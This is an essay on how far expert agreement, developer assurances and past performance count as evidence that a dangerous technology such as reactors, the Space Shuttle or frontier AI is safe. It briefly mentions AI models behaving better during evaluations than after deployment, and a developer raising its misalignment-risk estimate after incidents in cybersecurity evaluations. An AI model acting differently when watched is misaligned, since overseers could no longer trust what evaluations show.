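# How far expert agreement and past performance count as evidence that a new, dangerous technology is safe

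## What counts as evidence that a dangerous technology is safe?

Airliners, nuclear reactors and chemical plants can kill a great many people when they go wrong, and many researchers would now say the same of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Whoever decides whether such a technology is safe enough for wide use almost never has a measurement of its safety. They usually have expert opinion, the fact that nobody has shown the technology to be dangerous, its performance so far, and sometimes a written argument that it will do no unacceptable harm. How much each of these is worth as evidence is partly a question for social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people get knowledge from one another. Statisticians and safety engineers have their own answers, many of which go back to the missile and reactor programmes of the 1950s.

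### Safe and reliable

Something that engineers call safe may still hurt someone. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two big international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A tolerable (or acceptable) risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on their society's current values. ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes the word "safe" as a promise of protection from every hazard, and they advise drafters to avoid it where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

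Under this definition, every claim of safety includes a value judgement, so an expert who calls a plant safe is relying only partly on expertise. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick, but that estimate doesn't determine whether the town downwind should accept the risk. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that engineers and scientists can inform the answer to that second question but cannot settle it.

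A claim that a technology is safe also needs to specify the use it covers. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, its assumptions about operating conditions no longer held, and the rocket failed catastrophically. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) recounts this failure and concludes that a system is dependable only with respect to particular properties in a particular environment, and that a claim of dependability means very little without them.

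Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. It is narrower than safety, though people often confuse the two. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) illustrates the difference with an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into its condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, the computer did exactly that. But catalyst had just been added and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the open air.

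No component had failed, so testing each part on its own for longer would have found nothing. Dulac and colleagues give a similar account of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed because electrical noise from its unfolding legs matched the signal the software engineers expected on touchdown, and the software cut the engines too early. Safety doesn't require reliability either, since an operator who prevents an accident by ignoring the written procedure is unreliable but safe by the engineering definition.

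Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that, in practice, regulators express the safety of reactors and airliners as a kind of reliability, namely the probability of catastrophic failure. This makes sense if "failure" means a crash or meltdown of the whole system. The Mars lander failed in that sense, even if its legs and software worked. But when analysts calculate that probability from the failure rates of parts, they can miss accidents in which every part works.

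### Why nobody can simply look

An aircraft can be weighed, but its reliability is harder to measure because it is what Downer calls a negative property, one that consists in failures not happening. This causes little difficulty with ordinary equipment. An army can estimate how reliable its rifles are by counting how often they have jammed and assuming that the future will resemble the past. Nobody would accept that method for a reactor, which regulators have to judge before it runs, and often before anyone builds it.

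Ground tests alone cannot show that a critical aircraft subsystem is reliable enough. A common requirement is an average of at least a billion hours between failures, or more than 114,000 years. Testing many copies at once helps, but not nearly enough. Engineers therefore test the parts for as long as is practical, then calculate how the whole system will perform.

*The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson 2005) shows how calculations of accident risk can go wrong. In its example, an accident will happen only if two safety valves both fail, and experience puts the chance of a valve failing within a year at 1 in 500. Multiplying the two chances gives a 1 in 250,000 chance that both fail. This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more likely, and a single careless maintenance crew could damage both valves.

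That example involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about chance events. Even someone with a perfect description of the plant could not say whether the valves will fail this year, and a probability expresses that uncertainty well. The second is that the description itself may be wrong. Nobody could learn from statistics on single valves, however extensive, that the same crew services both. Hansson compares the first situation to roulette, where a gambler with a fair wheel can work out all the odds. He thinks new technologies are more like an unexplored jungle, where the explorer knows about the tigers and snakes but cannot put a number on the danger, and where there may be dangerous creatures that nobody has heard of. He uses the term "tuxedo syndrome" for risk analysts who carry on as though they were at the casino.

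Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned the second uncertainty into arithmetic. Suppose a careful report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the probability of the catastrophe *given that the report's argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

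A safety report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion gives only the probability if its argument is sound. If one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. A reader of the report should therefore put the total risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

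The rate of flawed arguments in this example is modest. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is close to a guess, as they admit. Still, defending the report's estimate requires a bold guess. For the flaw term to shrink to one in a billion, the chance of catastrophe would have to be about one in a million even if the safety argument were wrong. Doubt about an argument can in general lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall.

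### Four things people offer as evidence

**Expert testimony** is the most common kind of evidence, and a good deal of it deserves trust. Downer remarks that a society that builds bridges would be in trouble if it doubted its experts' figures for the strength of steel. But testimony can also be circular, as when experts cite their own earlier approval as evidence of safety. The baggage door of the DC-10 airliner failed in an accident at Windsor, Ontario, and again in a crash near Paris. After the second accident, an interviewer asked the head of the US aviation regulator how he could still consider the door safe. He replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it," according to the accident investigator C.O. Miller, whom Leveson quotes.

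**The lack of a refutation** means that nobody has shown the system to be unsafe. This is almost no evidence of safety unless capable people have looked hard for faults, using methods that would have exposed them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls the safety of advanced AI an evidence-of-absence problem, in which researchers have to justify the belief that an unacceptable failure will not occur, even though a model may behave better during an evaluation than afterwards.

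Past performance is valuable evidence because it comes from what happened rather than from opinion, but it can mislead. In 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a Milstar satellite in a useless orbit. The satellite cost $800 million and the launcher $433 million. Leveson reports that the risk analysis for the launch covered only problems from earlier flights. The analysts rated the generation of software constants as low risk because it had never caused trouble, and that was one of the critical factors in the loss.

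The last kind of evidence is **an argued case**. Engineers call it a safety case when it sets out in a structured way, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a given use. The National Research Council committee wanted something similar for software, with explicit claims and a document showing that those claims follow from the software's design and stated assumptions about its surroundings. The committee added that, as a rule of thumb, reviewing the document should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to write. An argued case normally draws on expert judgement, test results and past performance, and its advantage is that an outsider can find the step where it goes wrong.

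### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of all of this evidence. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the system is safe than if it is not. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless, however impressive it looks, because it is equally probable either way.

Suppose an official is 80% confident that a system is safe and consults a lenient expert, who would call 95% of safe systems safe but would also say the same of 80% of unsafe ones. Out of a thousand such systems, the official would expect 800 to be safe and 200 to be unsafe. The expert would approve 760 of the safe ones and 160 of the unsafe ones. Since 760 of the 920 approved systems are safe, the expert's approval should raise the official's confidence from 80% to only about 83%.

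A stricter expert might also approve 95% of safe systems but only 10% of unsafe ones. This expert would approve 760 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones, so an approval would raise the official's confidence to 760 out of 780, or about 97%. In odds, the official starts at 4 to 1 and multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is 95/80, or just under 1.2, for the lenient expert and 95/10, or 9.5, for the strict one.

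The two experts are equally good at recognising a safe system and differ only in how they would have judged an unsafe one. The official cannot learn this difference from their degrees or from how sure they sound, but it would help to know how often each has turned something down. A refusal from the lenient expert is much stronger evidence than an approval. That expert would refuse 40 safe systems and 40 unsafe ones, so a refusal would lower the official's confidence that the system is safe from 80% to 50%.

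The same reasoning applies to the other kinds of evidence. If nobody has looked for faults, a bad design is as likely as a good one to go unrefuted. If the feared accident is rare even with a bad design, a few years without one are about as likely with a bad design as with a good one. Officials in real cases don't know the exact probabilities, but it is still useful to estimate roughly how likely the evidence would be if the technology were dangerous.

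### Novelty and high stakes

A technology is novel, in the sense used here, when no class of similar things has a record that can stand in for its own. Novelty is a matter of degree. Hansson points out that statistics on an old car model's airbags are a fair guide to a new model's if the construction is essentially the same, but a poor one if the makers have changed it significantly. Without a comparison class, the official in the example has no good source for the 80%. The experts' percentages also have little basis, since they would have to come from earlier verdicts on comparable systems.

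A new technology may also carry dangers that nobody has thought of, but its novelty doesn't prove that they exist. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter warning that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might turn all the natural water on earth into polywater and end life. Polywater turned out not to exist, and Hansson observes that scientists might never have found that out if they had obeyed the warning. Sometimes a new technology also has an unexpected comparison class. Physicists who feared that a new particle accelerator might create a destructive form of matter could note that particles from space constantly strike the earth with the same or higher energies.

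Higher stakes reduce how much remaining doubt is acceptable, but they don't change the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Ord and colleagues observe that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is not worth anyone's attention, whereas the same chance of a billion deaths is equivalent, on average, to a thousand deaths. Navaie's practical rule is that the standard of evidence should rise as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse, so a 99.9% success rate, which is excellent in most AI research, may be far too low.

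Suppose that, in the official's case, an unsafe system would have a 1-in-100 chance of causing a disaster, and ignore the small risk that a safe one carries. The chance of disaster is about 1 in 575 after the lenient expert's approval and about 1 in 3,900 after the strict expert's. Either risk might be acceptable for a machine that could wreck a workshop. But if the disaster would destroy a city and the official wants the chance below one in a million, approvals from four strict experts or 46 lenient ones would be needed. Even those would be enough only if the experts' errors were independent, and they often aren't when experts have the same training and data.

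### The case of frontier AI

AI companies now warn about the dangers of their own models while also vouching for their safety. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model as "made safe for general use" and warned in the same announcement that, without safeguards, people could use its cybersecurity abilities to do harm, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*. When it released the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI, which also sells frontier models, has repeated its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" and wants international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

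## When does agreement among experts show that they know?

Each expert who approves a system should make an official more confident that it is safe, but how much more depends on whether the experts could all be making the same mistake. If they err independently, agreement among even a small panel is strong evidence. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed this in 1785 with the first jury theorem.

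As Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain in *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet considered a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent, larger groups are more likely to be right than smaller ones, and a huge group is almost certain to be right.

The effect is large even in small groups. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven about 92%. The majority of eleven is wrong only when at least six judges err on the same question, which seldom happens. Unanimous agreement is even stronger evidence. If the judges are equally good at recognising safe and unsafe systems, each approval multiplies the odds of safety by 70/30, so eleven approvals multiply them by about 11,000.

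Laypeople also have a more practical reason to defer, because they rarely have anything better to go on. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, remarks that for every Galileo there were hundreds of misguided contrarians, now forgotten. He cites the scholars Anderson and Collins, who accept that interests and biases affect scientific disputes but still think a layperson cannot do better than trust a scientific consensus. A large community can also divide up the work and so examine far more evidence than any one member could.

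### How shared errors shrink a panel

Experts who have the same teachers, data or assumptions will tend to be wrong together. To see what this costs, score each expert 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If each is right with probability p, a single score has a variance (a measure of scatter) of p(1 − p), and the total of n independent scores has a variance of np(1 − p). If the scores of any two experts have a correlation of r, the variance of the total grows to np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r). The share of experts who are right then varies as much as it would in an independent panel with only

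n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

members. This is the effective number of experts.

A hundred experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about five independent experts (100/20.8). If each expert were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong. With the correlation, it is wrong about one time in six, according to an approximation that *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies to teams of AI models. For the panel of eleven, the chance that the majority is right falls from 92% to about 80%. Adding more experts of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is five here. Reducing the correlation to 0.05 would make the hundred experts worth about 17.

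Statisticians have long known about this problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

Correlation reduces the value of unanimity even more. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong together about 5 times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.2 (on a slightly different measure from r), they were all wrong about 5 times in 10,000, and with 0.5 about 150 times in 10,000. If the advisers are equally accurate on safe and unsafe systems, unanimous approval from an independent panel has a likelihood ratio of about 140,000. At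 a correlation of 0.5, the ratio cannot exceed 67, because the panel would unanimously approve 1.5% of unsafe systems and at most 100% of safe ones.

Some correlation between experts' judgments is probably unavoidable, because people become competent by taking the same courses and reading the same results, which also gives them the same blind spots. In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' competence and independence are in basic tension. They conclude that the infallibility of huge groups follows only from unjustified premises, but that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones.

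### Why working separately is not enough

An obvious remedy is to keep the experts apart. Software engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a computer runs every version and uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

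Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests if their failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so they can't be explained just by the similar training that students at the same university might have had. One of these faults concerned whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

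Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They didn't blame inexperience alone, since the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. They cautioned that they had studied only one problem and short programs, so the result might not extend to other software.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical explanation of how such failures could arise. Let θ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. If two programmers work without any contact, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ². The average of this over all inputs is

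E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the rate at which the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So as long as some inputs are harder than others, even programmers who have never met will write programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

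The same is true of experts. Suppose experts err 1% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but 50% of the time on the tenth. Their average error rate is about 6%, so if their errors were independent, two experts would both be wrong on about 0.35% of questions. Instead, they would both be wrong on 2.5%, or seven times as many. Eckhardt and Lee give an example, based on an assumed spread of difficulty, in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate of the majority below one in a billion, but because difficulty varies, it takes seventeen.

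When most experts would get a question wrong, adding experts makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 60% of them would be wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75%. A good general record doesn't rule this out, because a profession could be right about almost everything and still be mostly wrong about the one question on which a new technology's safety depends.

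Recent experiments with AI have found the same pattern, but they also show that several judges can be better than one even when their errors are correlated. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the interceptor experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found 429 joint failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently, and traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Yet a single program failed an average of 387 times in a million tests, while a majority vote of three failed an average of 131 times, and about two thirds of the possible trios never failed.

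In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found smaller gains. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. These results are about code, not judgements of safety, but they are a reason to be wary of counting one AI model's repeated answers to the same question as separate opinions.

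Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways in which several components could fail at once and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to keep the failures separate. Someone assembling a panel of experts could likewise ask what might make all of them wrong, and then look for people who don't share that source of error.

### When knowledge is the best explanation

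Outsiders usually can't measure how correlated experts' errors are, but they can ask why the experts agree. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), argues that a consensus indicates knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. By consensus he means very wide agreement, with room for a few dissenters. The view that HIV causes AIDS is a consensus, for example, although a handful of scientists deny it.

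Miller considers three other explanations. The first is luck, as when someone reads the correct time from a stopped clock. The second is that experts share an error they are unlikely to discover. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Miller gives several separate reasons why this mistake persisted. A prominent scientist had published what seemed a definitive refutation of the rival theory, that bacteria were responsible. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. And drug companies had little interest in a theory that would lead doctors to replace years of antacids with one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to prove the rival theory, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize.

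Finally, experts may agree in public for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. Miller takes an example from the philosopher John Beatty. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, a consensus statement by leading geneticists. The geneticists disagreed considerably about what doses were safe, but they concealed this in the report. According to Beatty, they feared that physicists would claim radiation safety as their own subject if geneticists seemed divided, and they believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

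A reader in 1956 could not have detected this from the report. If a group would appear united whether or not its members agreed, its unity has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Individual geneticists may still have had excellent reasons for their estimates. Miller stresses that a consensus not based on knowledge may still be correct, but that the agreement gives no extra reason to believe it.

Miller proposes three conditions for ruling out these other explanations, each of which a community can meet more or less fully. The first is that its members share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their main terms. Miller doubts that the 1994 UN conference on population in Cairo met this condition. On one account, delegates agreed on a document partly because they could read phrases such as "reproductive rights" in different ways.

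The second condition is that varied lines of evidence all seem to support the conclusion. An error in one method is unlikely to appear in another that works differently. Miller requires only that the evidence *seem* to agree, because experts have no neutral way to weigh, say, animal studies against studies of human populations.

Miller's remaining condition is social diversity, which he defends with a thought experiment. In it, several different kinds of study support a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded all of them. Despite the variety of studies, the money would then explain the agreement better than knowledge would. Miller would want the consensus to include researchers with and without ties to the industry, and smokers as well as non-smokers. A socially diverse group also offers some protection against influences that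 nobody has thought of.

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees with this last condition. According to Miller, Stegenga thinks diversity often helps people consider all the evidence but isn't necessary in principle, since more rigorous methods of assessment could restrain bias. He also thinks too much diversity can make it harder to constrain people's judgements. Stegenga may be right where rigorous methods exist, but diversity is harder to replace in a field that is still working out how to test its claims.

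### What an outsider can check

Aviezer Tucker, another philosopher, offers a test that requires less knowledge of the evidence. As Miller describes it, knowledge best explains a consensus if nobody coerced the experts, there are enough of them, and no subgroup shares another property that would explain its agreement. Soviet biologists' support for Trofim Lysenko's theories did not meet the first condition, because dissenters risked the Gulag. Tucker compares the third condition, his main one, to a controlled experiment. If people with different interests, ideologies and loyalties all reach the same conclusion, none of those things can be the common cause of their agreement.

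Miller replies that different biases can push people in the same direction, as they did with ulcers. Tucker thinks such a coincidence is very unlikely in a large group, but his argument relies on counting only complete agreement as consensus. In Miller's example, 100 people each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. Real consensuses nearly always have a few dissenters, so several separate biases could quite easily produce a consensus.

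In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman suggested that a layperson faced with experts who disagree could look at how well each side argues and answers objections, how many other experts support it, what credentials it has, what interests might bias it, and how often it has been right. He warned against simply counting supporters. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. On Goldman's account, a second person's agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that this person would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false.

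David Coady and Jennifer Lackey have replied that agreement can be evidence even when the experts are not fully independent. People who take a belief from someone else may have chosen that source carefully and stayed alert for signs of error. Miller adds that researchers who rely on one another's results are dependent by design, and that discussion can improve a conclusion. Goldman's test is compatible with much of this, because he requires only partial independence and accepts that someone who thinks critically about another person's claim has some. For example, a reviewer who reads colleagues' analyses might endorse 95% of the sound ones and 70% of the flawed ones. Each endorsement would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which is weak evidence but stronger than a disciple's endorsement, which has a ratio of 1.

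It is less clear whether discussion helps in practice. In his survey, Miller cites some psychological studies in which public discussion led people towards the truth and others in which it made groups more extreme. Two of the scholars he discusses, Cass Sunstein and Miriam Solomon, would rather collect judgements that people have formed separately. An official could get some of the benefits of both approaches by asking each expert for a written opinion before the group meets, and keeping those opinions on file. Such a record would also have revealed the geneticists' disagreement.

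### Agreement about a technology that nobody has used

Miller's conditions are harder to meet before a technology is in use. One condition is that the experts share standards and meanings. Ten engineers may agree that a new reactor is "safe" while one means a meltdown every ten thousand years and another means one every million years. They may also disagree about what would count as evidence, since people in a new field have had little chance to learn which tests predict trouble. An official can clarify what the engineers mean by asking for the probability of a specific harm in a specific use, but disagreement about evidence can take years to resolve.

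Varied evidence is also scarcer than it looks. Before a reactor runs, engineers can offer tests of its parts, computer simulations, calculations of the chance of an accident and comparisons with older plants. If the simulations and calculations rest on the same assumption about how the coolant behaves, and the engineers also used that assumption to choose which parts to test, a mistake in it could undermine all three. Service experience would be a more independent check, but a new technology has none. Even with patients to examine, doctors kept to the mistaken consensus about ulcers for thirty years.

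Diversity may be the hardest of the three to achieve. The people who best understand a new technology have often helped to build it or studied under those who did, and many have a financial interest in it. Outsiders are easier to find but may know too little to judge. With frontier AI, an official should first check whether experts agree at all, since surveys of AI researchers show wide disagreement about the gravest risks.

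None of this justifies ignoring experts on new technologies. Judging safety involves many old questions, such as how much load a steel beam can carry, and a consensus on those can meet all of Miller's conditions. Consensus is weakest on whether the list of dangers is complete, which could easily be one of Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs, on which most experts make the same mistake. Agreement that a technology is dangerous needs the same scrutiny, because alarm can also spread among experts who share assumptions.

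An official who can consult only one more expert may learn more from one who uses a different method than from one who is more skilled. After approval from the strict expert described earlier, who approves 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, the odds of safety were 38 to 1. Suppose a second expert is just as strict but relies on the same model of the plant, and so would approve 80% of the unsafe systems that the first wrongly approved. If this expert would approve 95% of the safe ones, a second approval raises the odds only to about 45 to 1. Approval from a much weaker expert, who approves 90% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones but whose errors are independent of the first expert's, would raise them to about 86 to 1.

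## How much weight should the developers' own confidence carry?

The people who know most about a new technology usually work for the company or agency that built it. Officials will hear these people's assurances of safety first and most often. Those assurances may be the best evidence available or nearly worthless, depending on whether the developers would have said the same about a dangerous technology.

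### What developers know and outsiders don't

Some of what a developer knows never reaches anyone else. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. After an unusually cold flight in January 1985, Boisjoly inspected the used boosters and saw that hot gas had got past some of the rings, leaving the grease "black just like coal". He concluded that cold made the seals less reliable. Even a better-qualified outside expert could not have known this without access to the hardware. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* (1986) includes Boisjoly's testimony.

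Outsiders can also misread the evidence they see. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how members of the Challenger commission grew angry when they learned that a NASA manager had "waived" a safety constraint before flight after flight. They thought he had ignored it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review. Vaughan had made similar mistakes herself, and noticed them only after more than a year with the records.

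Developers also have a lot to lose from an accident, including their customers, their reputation and sometimes their own people. This is a real reason to trust them, but it weakens when the possible harm far exceeds what the developer owns, or when the rewards come years before any accident.

If a developer judges as well as the strict expert described earlier and reports its judgements faithfully, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. This is the best case, and the ratio can be much lower even if nobody lies.

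### Interest and selection

The obvious reason to discount a developer's confidence is that the developer stands to profit. If it persuades itself to approve 30% of the systems it would otherwise have refused, it will approve 37% of unsafe systems instead of 10%, and 96.5% of safe ones instead of 95%. The likelihood ratio of its approval then falls from 9.5 to 2.6. An official who was 80% confident that a system was safe before hearing of the approval would be about 91% confident afterward, instead of 97%.

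Developers can have an interest other than profit in sounding confident. Harry Jones of NASA recalls in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the Shuttle was unpopular and often at risk of cancellation. To win support, NASA greatly exaggerated how often it would fly and how much money it would save.

Selection is harder to see because it depends on who is missing from the project. People who think a project too dangerous tend not to join it, and some who do join leave later. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). A poll of the remaining physicists would have missed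 his doubts.

If 90% of qualified engineers would be confident in a system that was safe, and 40% in one that was not, the confidence of a randomly chosen engineer has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. But if worried engineers are only a quarter as likely as confident ones to work for the developer, about 97% of its staff will be confident if the system is safe and 73% if it isn't, so the ratio for a member of staff is only about 1.3. If no worried engineer would work there, the staff would all be confident whether or not the system was safe, and their agreement would not be evidence that it is.

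Selection doesn't make the individual engineers' reasons worse, and officials can still examine those reasons. Selection also affects the developer's opponents. An organisation that exists to warn about a technology will mostly attract people who already fear it, so officials should discount its staff's unanimous alarm in the same way.

### Persuasion and pressure

A developer that wants approval will produce a polished safety case whether or not its system is safe, so the existence of such a case is almost no evidence of safety. Its contents are evidence only if they would have been different for a dangerous system.

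A developer's test results are often weak evidence of safety, even when they are genuine, because the developer chooses which ones to show. Suppose a safe system has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance. If an official names three tests in advance, a safe system is 5.8 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass all three. If the developer instead runs all ten and presents three passes of its own choosing, a safe system is only about 1.06 times as likely to produce them, since even an unsafe system will pass at least three tests about 95% of the time.

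A developer can also stop estimating risks when the results are discouraging. Jones describes a NASA risk analysis of the Apollo moon programme that put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's head thought that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Apollo's later success seemed to vindicate him, and the Shuttle's designers continued to avoid such analyses.

Companies can also use uncertainty to persuade. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), an essay by one writer at a research institute that is strongly critical of AI companies, compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with two advertisements. In 1954 the tobacco industry pointed out that numerous scientists questioned the statistics on smoking and lung cancer, and in 1997 Mobil said that science would probably know more about global warming within a decade. The comparison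 is hostile, and OpenAI may be right that much remains uncertain. But a company could say such things about a harmless product or a deadly one, so such statements are not evidence of safety.

Pressure on dissenters makes a lack of objections weaker evidence that a design is safe. Suppose ten engineers review a design, and each has a 30% chance of spotting a fault if the design is unsafe and a 2% chance of wrongly suspecting one if it is safe. If they all judge independently and speak freely, an unsafe design gets through without an objection only about 3% of the time, and a lack of objections is 29 times as likely for a safe design as for an unsafe one. If each engineer with a doubt has only a one-in-five chance of voicing it, an unsafe design gets through 54% of the time and the ratio falls to 1.8. An official reading the minutes could not tell which kind of review had taken place, because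 both would record no objections.

### The Space Shuttle

When the Shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* (1996). On 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, an O-ring in one of Challenger's boosters failed. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch and all seven people aboard died.

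In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

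The managers' figure was hard to reconcile with the history of rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

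Jones describes how the low risk estimates got into official studies. One of the Shuttle's planned cargoes contained plutonium, so NASA had to estimate the chance of a launch accident. The first study found that boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA set this rate aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". The US Air Force objected that the change had no quantitative justification.

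Feynman recorded several estimates of the chance that a Shuttle main engine would fail, and who gave each one. NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000, while their engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. The engineers therefore disagreed among themselves as well as with the managers, and those who built the engines put the chance of failure over thirty times lower than the government engineers who oversaw them.

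The Shuttle fleet flew 135 missions and lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about one in 68. If the chance of loss on every flight had been 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, the probability of exactly two losses would have been about 24%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Two losses were therefore roughly 260,000 times more likely under the engineers' figure. Feynman collected some of the engineers' estimates after the Challenger accident, when they had reason to be more pessimistic, but this could not have affected the range safety officer's count of failures.

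Even the engineers were probably too confident about the early shuttle flights. NASA's safety office later put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, according to the space news site collectSPACE. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, which describes this kind of retrospective analysis, Hamlin (2011) explains that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main sources. The risk fell markedly only after the accidents had revealed those sources.

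### How NASA came to accept the damage

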